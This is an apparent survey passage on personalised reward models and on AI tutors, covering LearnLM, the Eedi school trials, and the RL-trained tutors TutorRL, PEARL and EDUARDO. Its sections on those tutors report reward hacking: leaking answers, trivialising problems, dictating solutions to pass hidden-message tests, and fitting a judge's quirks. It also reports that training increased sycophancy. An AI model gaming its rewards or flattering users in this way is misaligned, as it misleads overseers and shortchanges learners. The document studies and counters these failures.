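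*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) provides a large dataset that uses simulated users rather than real people. It contains eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts, all scored by ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is a weighted mixture of these reward models.

A researcher can create thousands of simulated users by drawing new weights at random, and know exactly how each would judge every answer. These users vary more than those made by asking a model to judge as a person of a certain age or occupation would. For about half the prompts, no answer won a majority among 1,000 PersonalLLM users, whereas with 1,000 such personas this happened for roughly a tenth of prompts. As a group, the PersonalLLM users also matched the spread of American opinion in surveys better than several language models did.

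That comparison is at the level of a population, so it doesn't show whether any simulated user resembles an actual person. Zollo and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their users are realistic. Reward factorisation assumes the same kind of weighted sum that was used to build PersonalLLM's users, so it will suit them, but real people's tastes may not have that form.

Results on the same dataset can come from either simulated choices or real ratings. Shenfeld and colleagues reported good results for PReF on PRISM using simulated choices. When Rezk and colleagues tested PReF on the PRISM participants' real ratings, it scored 74%, four points below the shared model.

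### People do not always agree with themselves

People are less consistent than a simulated user with a fixed scoring formula, which makes the same choice every time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent when they had originally called one answer much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%).

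This limits how accurate a reward model can appear. If a person has a settled preference on every pair but makes the opposite choice 20% of the time, two choices on the same pair will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the figure in this small study. A perfect reward model would predict only 80% of that person's choices. The 86% and 88% that Dong and colleagues obtained with simulated users would be unattainable, and a score in the seventies would be close to the limit.

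Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether people always have settled preferences. One PRISM participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In a fifth of 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no real opinion about an answer, or form one on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. A personalised reward model trained on only a few of a person's choices could easily be fitted to these chance variations rather than to lasting preferences.

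Language models that simulate particular people are not yet a good substitute for them. Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models and rank them, then asked GPT-4o to do the same in the role of each participant. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the four models almost correctly. But GPT-4o identified a person's favourite model only 40% of the time when it read their actual conversations, and 32% of the time when it held its own. Guessing would give 25%, and the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Such simulations may be adequate for deciding which model is more popular, but personalisation depends on predicting what each individual prefers. Newer simulators may do better, since this one used a simple prompt and an old model.

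### A rubric is not a choice

Personalized RewardBench avoids simulated users by starting from needs that real people described. These needs may even be a better target than people's choices, because someone who explains a problem at length has thought about what would help. However, the person who asked never saw the two answers. An answer can cover all five points of a rubric and still be too long, or too obvious to someone who knows the subject. The person might also have changed their mind about what mattered after reading a good answer that ignored the rubric.

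The LLM judge in this test agreed with the annotators on 97.5% of pairs, but both applied the same rubric. LLM judges are much worse at predicting user satisfaction. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), real users reviewed personalised research reports, and four LLM judges predicted which parts the users would like. The judges did no better than a rule that always gave the most common answer.

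The follow-up with PRISM participants is therefore valuable, because they judged models tuned to their own earlier ratings. Kirk and colleagues compared a personalised model with an embedding for each user, a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings, the original model, and a model that received a description of the user in its prompt. Without knowing which model was which, participants chose the personalised model's first answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the original's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the personalised model only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale.

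Most of the benefit thus came from training on a varied group of people, and only a little from knowing which person was asking. The prompted model did poorly partly because its answers were shorter, and a stronger model would probably have made better use of the description. Both forms of training also made the models somewhat more sycophantic, and participants rated more sycophantic models higher even after the researchers adjusted for length.

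## LearnLM: training Google's models to teach, and the classroom trials

A tutor often has to hold back help that an ordinary assistant would give. If it supplies each step as soon as a pupil hesitates, it does the work the pupil was meant to learn from. If it keeps asking questions when the pupil doesn't know how to continue, the pupil stays stuck and may stop trying. Education researchers call this the assistance dilemma. The right amount of help depends on the pupil and the problem, and it can change within a conversation.

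General-purpose chatbots tend to help too much. In *LearnLM*, Google's LearnLM Team (2024) attributed this to tuning that leads them to present information by default, whereas a human tutor would engage the pupil. The team trained LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model, to behave more like a tutor, and Google later tested it in schools.

### When a chatbot gives too much help

*Launched*, a post by Eedi, the British company whose maths platform hosted those tests, summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025). Students with an unconstrained AI tutor did better while they were using it, so their practice scores alone would have made the tutor look successful. On a later test without it, they did significantly worse than students who had never had access to AI. Eedi's post says this happened because the tool had done the work for them.

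A trial at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025 also found harm. Researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the assistant made students less engaged and lowered their grades. With only 30 professors, a few unusual classes could have affected the result.

For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Students generally did better while they had the AI, but results were mixed once they had to work without it. Tools with safeguards, such as tutors that reason step by step instead of giving direct answers, looked more promising than general chatbots. By November, an updated review with the same title (2026) counted 52 papers with strong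 causal evidence.

### Rewarding a tutor for following a teacher's instructions

Google decided not to choose a definition of good teaching, although training a tutor with a reward model seems to require one. After speaking to schools, education companies and public agencies, its team concluded that the ideal behaviour of an AI tutor varies too much between ages, subjects, cultures and teaching philosophies for a single definition. Good behaviour in one setting can even contradict good behaviour in another. A teacher introducing equations may want the tutor to show a full worked example, while a teacher assigning a revision exercise may want it to give no help until the pupil has made an attempt.

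Google trained LearnLM to follow whatever teaching instructions it received. A teacher or developer writes these as a system instruction, a text placed before the conversation that takes precedence over anything the pupil says later. It can contain strict rules, such as "do not reveal the answer", and looser guidance, such as "use a motivating tone". The developers Google consulted particularly wanted a tutor that would follow the strict rules even when a pupil tried to get round them.

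Google trained LearnLM with supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Each fine-tuning conversation began with an instruction describing the teaching in that conversation. The instructions had to be specific. If every conversation had begun with "You are a helpful tutor", the model would have learned to ignore the sentence because it didn't help predict the tutor's next message. For the reward model, human raters judged how well replies followed the instruction.

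The LearnLM Team found that reinforcement learning was significantly more effective than fine-tuning alone, because raters' preferences can capture subtle differences in how well a reply follows an instruction late in a long conversation.

This method differs from those in earlier sections by using one reward model for everyone and letting the instruction change what it rewards. Suppose a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks for the answer. The reply "x = 5" should score badly if the teacher has told the tutor not to reveal answers, and well if the teacher has asked for an answer key. The pupil's wish to be finished does not affect the score. The reward model measures whether the reply obeyed the instruction, not whether the pupil learned, so a tutor that carefully followed a bad instruction would score as well as one that followed a good one.

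Google also began mixing its teaching data into all three stages of Gemini's own training, instead of training a finished model further on teaching. That further training risks damaging the model's other abilities, and the developer must repeat it whenever a better base model appears. The instructions made the mixing possible by specifying when the model should act as a tutor and when it should answer normally.

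### What teaching experts thought

The team tested LearnLM with people who had advanced degrees and at least two years' experience as tutors. Some of them played pupils in 49 scenarios, each time talking to LearnLM and another model, in either order, without knowing which was which. Other experts read the pairs of conversations and rated which tutor was better on a seven-point scale. They made 10,192 assessments of 2,360 conversations.

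The experts preferred LearnLM, with an average preference strength of 31% over GPT-4o, 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures measure how strongly the experts leaned towards LearnLM, not the share of comparisons it won. Newer versions had replaced all the models by the time the results appeared, so the ranking is only of historical interest.

LearnLM was Gemini 1.5 Pro with the teaching data added, so comparing the two still gives fairly direct evidence that the training changed the model's behaviour in a way that tutors approve of. The comparison doesn't show whether anyone learned more, because the "pupils" were experts who presumably knew the material already.

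LearnLM no longer exists as a separate line of models. Some of its improvements went into Gemini 2.0 in late 2024. By the end of 2025, Google had built LearnLM's teaching abilities into the Gemini family and recommended Gemini 2.5 Pro to anyone who wanted to repeat its experiments.

### The 2025 trial with Eedi

In May and June 2025, Google and Eedi tested LearnLM with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. The LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, describe the design. Pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice questions, and a wrong answer to the first question in a unit triggered one of three kinds of help:

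- a hint written in advance for that particular mistake;
- a text chat with an expert human tutor;
- a text chat with LearnLM, in which a human tutor checked every message before the pupil saw it.

The platform randomly assigned pupils to either hints or tutoring. Each time a pupil in the tutoring group started a chat, the platform randomly assigned that chat to the human tutor or LearnLM.

The supervising tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages unchanged, or 76.4% counting those with edits of one or two characters, which usually removed or changed an emoji. A later review of the tutors' changes found no harmful content and five factual errors.

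The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each kind of help. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which are ranges that have a 95% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model.

| Measure | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) | 33.3% |
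| Any later question on the same topic | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) | 66.7% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) | 25.0% |

The last row matters most because it covers a question on a new topic that pupils answered without help. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4 and an estimated 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. That is encouraging, but the interval includes zero, and Eedi later described these findings as "signposts, not conclusions". The advantage over written hints was 10 percentage points and much more certain.

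Pupils' opinions would have been a poor guide to these results. Tutoring was far better than hints at getting pupils to correct a mistake, but those who had tutoring rated its helpfulness at 3.9 out of 5, and those who had hints gave 3.6. Only 27 pupils answered the survey, so even that small difference is uncertain.

### Why the trial says little about the reward model

The 66.2% reflects the combined effect of LearnLM's training to follow teaching instructions, a prompt telling it to guide pupils towards finding their own mistakes, an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer, and an experienced tutor's corrections to its drafts. To measure the effect of the training alone, the researchers would have needed another group of pupils tutored by an ordinary Gemini model with the same prompt and supervision. The earlier comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro isolated the training, but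 it measured experts' opinions instead of learning.

Eedi's *AI in education 7 five things I learned* gives the working hypothesis that the AI made pupils reflect on their reasoning because its prompt told it to, while the human tutors quickly identified the misconception and fixed it. If so, human tutors might have done as well with the same instruction and more time. The training could still have helped by making the model follow the prompt reliably, but no one tested this.

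Supervision probably mattered too, since without it LearnLM might have lost some pupils' attention altogether. Of the changes that tutors made to LearnLM's drafts, 44.3% adjusted the pace of the conversation, often because pupils were getting frustrated, and another 19.5% adjusted the tone or persona. One tutor described how LearnLM would ask a child who had found the answer to dig deeper, when the child understood it and wanted to leave. This is the assistance dilemma again, with the model erring towards too little help. An instruction to ask guiding questions doesn't specify when to stop asking them.

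The design may also have understated LearnLM's advantage. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from its drafts, and at least some of them also taught sessions without AI. If they used the same questioning in those sessions, the two kinds of tutoring would have become more alike.

### The 2026 trial and the value of knowing the pupil

Eedi and Google DeepMind ran a second trial in 2026 to find out whether the results would hold in a larger group and on an independent test, and whether an AI tutor teaches better when it has information about the individual pupil. According to Eedi, the trial included 1,525 pupils at ten British secondary schools. This time each pupil received only one kind of help throughout. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the trial's public registration, lists four groups.

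| Group | Planned number of pupils | Help after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | 225 | Fixed explanations and practice questions |
| AI tutor | 375 | Chat with an AI that knows the question, the pupil's answer and the likely misconception |
| AI tutor with personal context | 375 | The same, plus the pupil's past performance, earlier misconceptions and place in the curriculum |
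| Human tutor | 225 | Chat with an expert tutor working without AI |

Human tutors again reviewed every AI message. The main outcome was the pupils' score on Star Maths, a standardised test they took before and after the trial.

*5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (Toppo, 2026) reports results for 1,179 pupils. After tutoring by either AI or a human, pupils answered a similar follow-up question correctly 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 43% after standard practice. But on the Star Maths test, which 916 pupils took twice, those with an AI tutor scored about the same as those given standard practice, and those with a human tutor scored slightly lower.

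The tutors helped pupils with mistakes they had just made, but this did not carry over to a broad test of mathematics. One likely reason is that tutored pupils covered less material in more depth. Pupils also used the platform for only one lesson of 30 to 35 minutes a week over ten weeks, less than six hours in total, and the tutor appeared only after mistakes. A large gain on a general test would have been surprising after so little teaching. The tutors were also compared with other practice on the same mistakes, which may itself have helped.

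Tutored girls did slightly better on Star Maths than girls in the standard group, but tutored boys did worse than boys in that group, especially with human tutors. The researchers suggest that some boys may see a conversation after every mistake as a sign of failure. They are right to treat this finding as tentative, because dividing the pupils by sex leaves few in each group.

Giving the AI personal context about pupils did not noticeably improve results. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, thinks it was probably unnecessary because the AI already knew the misconception behind each mistake. Her explanation is plausible, since Eedi links every wrong answer in its multiple-choice questions to a particular misconception. For example, a pupil who solves 3x + 5 = 20 and chooses x = 25/3 has probably added 5 to 20 instead of subtracting it. A tutor who knows this has most of what it needs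 to help with that question, even without knowing the pupil's earlier mistakes.

However, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from personal context. According to the registration, it had only a 58.6% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.1 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores are spread.) That calculation assumed 1,200 pupils, so with 916 the chance would have been lower. An effect of that size would be worth having. Barshay reports that Accelerate, a research organisation, equated 0.11 standard deviations in another maths study with about three months of learning. The trial had a 99.2% chance of detecting an effect twice as large, so it is better evidence against a big benefit than against a modest one.

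Supervision could also have hidden some of the effect. If the AI without personal context wrote a message that was too difficult, the human tutor could rewrite it before the pupil saw it. Personal context might be more useful when no one checks the messages. Eedi began a trial in September 2026 with more than 15,000 students, in which the AI talks to them directly and people step in only if a conversation goes wrong.

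The 2026 trial added the pupil's history to the prompt and left the reward unchanged, so it didn't test a personalised reward model. But it suggests that such a model would have to improve on a tutor that is already told what the pupil has just got wrong, which is a harder standard than a tutor given no information about the pupil.

### Other trials comparing AI and human tutors

In early December 2026, several news reports said that AI tutors had done worse than people, but these reports were not about the Eedi trial. One study came from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, an exam board and publisher. Its *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes AI maths teaching as fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, says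 that one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback.

*How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025) describes a separate trial led by Megan Ennion, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge. About 150 students at a sixth-form college attempted eight maths questions that were deliberately too hard for them. Each student could get help from a human teacher, a simplified version of Khanmigo (the AI tutor of the non-profit Khan Academy), or the internet. The teacher and the AI both gave hints but not answers.

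Zhang (2026), in *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says that students with the teacher solved the most problems. After the second set of questions, students with the AI reported more effort than those with the teacher. Afterwards, 5.8% of the teacher's students said they felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with the AI and 32% of those using the internet. Since the AI and the teacher had the same policy on giving answers, the difference must have come from something else. Ennion thinks teachers are better at noticing confusion and frustration and adapting to them. The trial took place at one college, and it measured what students did with help available, so it can't show who would have remembered more.

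### Pupils who avoid a good tutor

A tutor can also fail because pupils don't want to talk to it. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports on a large study of Khan Academy's maths program. Access to Khanmigo did not improve pupils' maths performance beyond the gains from practising on Khan Academy alone. As the headline indicates, Khanmigo withheld answers and asked questions that pupils didn't want.

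In another trial, the tutor appeared automatically, and pupils could move on only after answering correctly. According to Chalkbeat, an education news organisation, pupils with this tutor worked more slowly but more accurately. A week later, without AI, they were slightly more likely than a control group to answer similar questions correctly. But pupils working at home can usually close the program or open a chatbot that will give them the answer.

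Barshay also describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor that speaks through a cartoon version of the pupil's own teacher. Teachers offered it to 6,000 pupils in Arizona, and half of them used it for at least two problems a week. These pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, a difference that Accelerate equated with three months of learning. The study wasn't randomised, so the regular users may have scored higher because they were more motivated. Still, pupils' preferences matter even when the teacher decides how the tutor should behave, because pupils can only learn from a tutor they are willing to use.

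## Rewarding a tutor for what a simulated student learns

LearnLM's reward model judged whether a tutor followed a teacher's instructions, so the reward did not depend on whether the student learned. To reward learning, a developer has to test the student after every training dialogue, and reinforcement learning needs many dialogues. A typical training run for EDUARDO, a tutor released in October 2026, used about 25,600 dialogues in 10 to 12 hours, with 16 attempts at a test problem after each one. No school could supply that many pupils, so researchers use a second language model as a simulated student.

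A simulated student makes learning easy to measure, but a tutor may find ways to raise the student's score without teaching. The simplest is answer leakage, in which the tutor gives the student the solution instead of helping the student reach it. TutorRL, PEARL and EDUARDO are mathematics tutors trained with different rewards meant to prevent this.

### TutorRL: success on the problem just discussed

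In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor, which later work calls TutorRL. The student was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which stayed unchanged. The student worked on problems it could solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time.

After a dialogue of at most 16 turns, the student gave several final answers to the problem with the whole conversation still in its context. An LLM judge then read the dialogue and gave four verdicts, two on whether the tutor had leaked the solution and two on whether it had been helpful. The reward was:

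reward = solve rate + λ × (pedagogy − 1)

The solve rate is the share of the student's final answers that are correct. Pedagogy is 1 if all four verdicts are to accept the dialogue and 0 otherwise. The reward is therefore the solve rate for an accepted dialogue, and the solve rate minus λ for a rejected one, where λ is the weight the developer puts on good teaching.

Stating the answer raises the first term because the student only has to copy it. Suppose one tutor states the answer and its student gets 95% of final answers right, while another gives hints and its student gets 60% right. If λ is 0, the first tutor's reward is 0.95 and the second's is 0.60. If λ is 0.5 and the judge rejects only the first dialogue, the first tutor's reward falls to 0.45 while the second's stays at 0.60. The two rewards are equal when λ is 0.35.

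Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor at each of six weights and tested it on 500 new problems.

| Weight λ | Rise in student's solve rate, in percentage points | Dialogues with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training with no weight on pedagogy tripled the leakage rate. Tutors trained with a low weight also found less obvious shortcuts, such as reducing the problem to a question like "2+3=?". Higher weights generally reduced leakage, but the tutor trained with a weight of 1.0 leaked more than the one trained with 0.75, so a developer would have to find a good weight by trial and error.

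This reward also leaves some incentive to leak even when λ is large. If the judge will reject a dialogue anyway, the tutor still earns more when the student gets the answer right. The team tried a stricter version in which every rejected dialogue earned −λ, whatever the solve rate. With λ at 1.0, leakage fell to 5.3%, but the student's solve rate rose by only 12.6 points.

It is hard to know which of these tutors taught best, because a student can raise the solve rate by copying without learning anything. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper measure would test later whether the student can apply the lesson elsewhere.

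### PEARL: eight criteria for the whole dialogue

*PEARL*, a tutoring paper from May 2026 that shares its name with the personalisation study mentioned earlier, drops the test after the dialogue. A trained LLM judge instead reads the complete dialogue and scores it on eight criteria:

- accuracy
- control of answer leakage
- completeness
- cognitive load, or whether the tutor presents a manageable amount of information
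- Socratic guidance, meaning questions that lead the student to reason
- metacognition, or getting the student to reflect on that reasoning
- adaptation to the student
- emotional support

If the tutor doesn't finish the lesson, the dialogue scores zero on all eight criteria. This prevents a tutor from collecting points for thoughtful questions without getting the student to a solution. The algorithm rounds each score to one of five levels so that tiny differences don't drive training. It then rescales the scores for each criterion separately before averaging them, much as GDPO does.

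PEARL has a more elaborate simulated student than TutorRL. The simulator lists the knowledge each problem requires and records which pieces the student has mastered. It also gives the student five traits, including perseverance and attention. Before each reply, a planning step chooses a behaviour, such as a partly correct attempt or a request for help.

The finished tutor has 30 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in training, graded its dialogues on the eight criteria. Experienced teachers also compared its dialogues with those of other tutors, without knowing which tutor had produced each one.

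| Tutor | Average score from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average score from PEARL's own judge | Teachers preferred PEARL | Teachers preferred this tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 84.2 | 92.9 | | |
| Same model before training | 69.1 | 79.6 | 64.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7 | 91.8 | 38.3% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.4 | 93.9 | 38.1% | 55.8% |

The largest improvements were in leakage control, which rose from 41.1 to 76.5 on Gemini's scale, and metacognition, which rose from 37.0 to 82.6. The teachers' preferences are good evidence that training improved the tutor. But PEARL's judge ranked the tutor above GPT-5.1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and the teachers ranked it below, so the tutor probably also learned to match some quirks in that judge's scoring.

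The tutor's dialogues also became too long. Reinforcement learning initially increased the average from about 7 rounds to nearly 17. A small penalty for extra turns brought this back to 6.9 rounds and raised the judge's accuracy score, but somewhat reduced guidance and adaptation.

### EDUARDO: a new problem with the tutor's words hidden

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), from the ETH Zurich group that developed TutorRL, return to testing the student, but with a different test. They argue that TutorRL's main fault was testing the student on the problem it had just discussed, with the tutor's words still available.

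EDUARDO's student discusses one problem and then attempts a variant with the same method but different numbers. In one pair, the first problem is to find m² − 2m + 1, where m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0. The variant is to find r² − 5r + 10, where r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0. The answers are 8 and 14, so copying the first answer would earn nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the variants, and the team kept a variant only if Gemini reached the same answer when it solved the problem again from scratch. The dataset has 8,671 pairs.

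During the test, the word "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor said. The student can still read its own messages, so the tutor can improve the result only by getting the student to write something useful.

An LLM judge also applies two checks to each dialogue, deciding each check by a majority of three votes. The dialogue fails the first if the tutor says something false, confirms a wrong step, or leaves a student's mistake unaddressed at the end. It fails the second if the tutor, even by asking a question, gives the answer, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or leaves the student only arithmetic to do.

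The reward depends on the result of the checks and on whether the student improved. "Before" is the share of 16 attempts at the variant that the student gets right without tutoring, and "after" is the same share after the dialogue.

| Case | Reward |
|---|---|
| The dialogue fails either check | −0.2 |
| It passes both, and the student improves | (after − before) / (1 − before) × length discount |
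| It passes both, and the student does not improve | after − before |

Suppose the student solves the variant in 4 of 16 attempts before the dialogue and 9 of 16 after it. Its success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.5625. Dividing this increase of 0.3125 by the largest possible increase, 0.75, gives a gain of 0.42 before the length discount. If the tutor leaked the solution, the reward is −0.2, even if the student then solves all 16. If the tutor passes both checks but confuses the student so badly that the student solves none, the reward is −0.25, slightly worse than for leaking.

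The length discount applies when the tutor's replies exceed 150 tokens or its private reasoning exceeds 512 tokens per turn. If every reply were 300 tokens long and the reasoning stayed within its limit, the discount would be 0.5, and the reward in the example would fall from 0.42 to 0.21.

In TutorRL, the developer has to balance λ against the benefit of telling the student the answer. Macina, Kapur and Sachan expected the new test to remove most of that benefit, so they used one fixed penalty for tutors with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters.

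### What happened without the checks

The team retrained the 4-billion-parameter tutor, removing one part of the design at a time. They tested every version on 494 new problems, with the variant and the hidden messages in place. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the teaching from 1 to 5.

| Version | Student's gain | Dialogues with a leaked solution | Teaching rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 |
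| Without the two checks | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 |
| Trained without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 3.18 |
| Trained without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 |

Without the checks, leakage rose from 31% to 61%, but the student's gain barely changed, since the difference between 0.25 and 0.23 is well within the margin of error. A reward based only on this gain therefore could not be used to distinguish a tutor that taught from one that gave away solutions, even though the test used a new problem and hid the tutor's messages.

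Macina and colleagues explain that the student did about equally well whether it worked out a solution or copied one. If the student repeats the tutor's solution in its own message, the solution remains visible during the test. During development, the team saw tutors exploit this by stating an answer and asking the student to repeat it. They now count this dictation as a failure of the first check. Leaking did not raise the gain much or lower it, so without a penalty the reward did not discourage it.

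The simulated student also seems least like a pupil here, because a language model can follow a worked solution in its context almost immediately, whereas a pupil can copy one from the board and understand very little of it.

The other two removals are harder to interpret. Without the new problem, the tutor was again rewarded for telling the student the answer, and leakage rose to 47% despite the checks. Without hidden messages, leakage was only 13%, but 27% of that tutor's replies were empty because its private reasoning ran over the limit, and an empty reply cannot leak anything. The team trained each version only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

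Even with the full design, the smaller models leaked often. The 9-billion-parameter tutor leaked in 25% of dialogues. The 14-billion-parameter tutor leaked in 32%, down from 98% before training. The largest leaked in 9%, about as often as before training.

Leakage rates from different studies are not comparable. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model behind TutorRL leaked in 29% of dialogues in the first study and 93% in the EDUARDO study, where TutorRL leaked in 83%. The rates probably differ mainly because the EDUARDO study used a stricter definition, under which naming the method too early can count as leaking the solution.

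The student's gain is also a poor way to rank tutors. TutorRL and its untrained base model still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, although both leaked answers in most dialogues, and the gains from the competent tutors all fell between 0.19 and 0.29. Much of the improvement seems to come from the student's own attempts at the first problem. A control group of students who worked on that problem without a tutor would have shown how much.

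### The largest model and the frontier models

Training raised the 27-billion-parameter model's gain from 0.22 to 0.29, compared with 0.21 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Unlike the Gemini models, though, EDUARDO had trained with this student. Its teaching rating rose from 4.20 to 4.50, but its rating for accuracy and suitable language fell from 4.77 to 4.56, despite the check for false statements.

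The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a more independent test, TutorMoments, in August 2026. Zhang, Ross and colleagues describe in *When Help is Unhelpful* how they built it from transcripts of real maths tutoring in the United States. Experienced teachers marked moments when a tutor should have given more support or demanded more thinking. A language model takes over from the tutor at one of these moments and writes three replies to a simulated student. An LLM-based scoring system then assesses whether the model supported the student when needed, challenged them when they were ready, and avoided helping too much.

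Each model takes the test under each of two prompts. The plain prompt tells the model to use its knowledge of great tutoring. The other explains the balance between support and challenge, which effectively gives the model the grading rubric. The EDUARDO team ran the test on 100 moments, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Tutor | Support, plain prompt | Challenge, plain prompt | Avoids too much help, plain prompt | Support, with rubric | Challenge, with rubric | Avoids too much help, with rubric |
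|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDUARDO, 27 billion | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Same model before training | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

With the plain prompt, EDUARDO scored much higher than its base model and had the highest scores for support and for avoiding too much help. Its lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash is too small to be reliable with 100 moments, though. With the rubric, all three frontier models scored higher than EDUARDO on challenge and on avoiding too much help.

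Putting the rubric in the base model's prompt made it challenge students more than training did. The untrained model scored 0.60 on challenge with the rubric, while EDUARDO scored 0.44 without it. A developer who can write a good prompt for a frontier model might therefore gain little from this kind of training. EDUARDO's advantage is that it needs less computation. With the plain prompt, it used about 155 tokens of private reasoning per reply, compared with about 369 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 970 for its own base model. The length discount accounts for part of that reduction.

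These scores can be compared only with others in the table. In the original test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.21 on challenge with the plain prompt, less than half its score here. The EDUARDO team used a different simulated student and judge, and fewer moments. Human tutors scored 0.18 on challenge in the original test, but Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) warns against concluding from this that AI tutors are better than people, because the teachers had looked for moments that could have gone better. Challenge is also the least reliable of the three scores, since the scoring system often failed to recognise it.

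### What training changed without being asked

The EDUARDO reward does not specify any teaching technique, so changes in the tutor's habits suggest what it encourages. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the 27-billion-parameter model's moves on TutorMoments into 13 types.

| Type of move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify or explain | 9.0% | 21.8% |
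| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Praise, check-ins and confirming answers | 1.7% | 2.0% |

Explaining too much and supplying answers both declined, as expected, because the checks penalise them. Requests for justification more than doubled, although the tutor was not directly rewarded for them. Macina and colleagues point out that these requests make the student write out its reasoning, which is the only part of the dialogue it can use in the test.

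However, the tutor's instructions during training may have contributed. It was told to let the student choose the method, and that students remember best what they put into their own words. That comes close to recommending that the tutor ask for justification. The model may partly have learned to follow this advice even when the prompt no longer contained it.

The tutor stopped setting independent work. Stepping back to let a pupil try the next problem alone is often right, but the benefit appears over several problems. Each EDUARDO dialogue covers only one, so the reward gives no credit for time spent on independent work. Ai2 found that human tutors step back much more often than language models do.

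Encouragement stayed rare because it earns no reward. After training, questions and requests for justification made up almost two-thirds of the tutor's moves, while praise, check-ins and confirmations made up only 2%. Real pupils may not tolerate this indefinitely, as a simulated student does. In the LearnLM trial, tutors often had to intervene when persistent questioning frustrated pupils. PEARL's reward includes emotional support, and EDUARDO's developers suggest adding similar objectives.

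### What MathTutorBench's reward model measures

Much of the other evidence for these tutors comes from a reward model for teaching, which Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained as part of *MathTutorBench*, a set of tests for maths tutors. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and uses the Bradley-Terry approach on pairs of tutor replies. In each pair, the preferred reply has more of the qualities that the team associates with good teaching, such as guiding questions, and reveals less of the solution.

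The team tested it on 482 replies by novice teachers that expert teachers had rewritten. It scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time. Existing general reward models did only slightly better than chance, so training on what people like in a chatbot's answers evidently teaches a model little about what experts like in a tutor's replies. LLM judges preferred the expert's version less than 70% of the time, even with detailed instructions.

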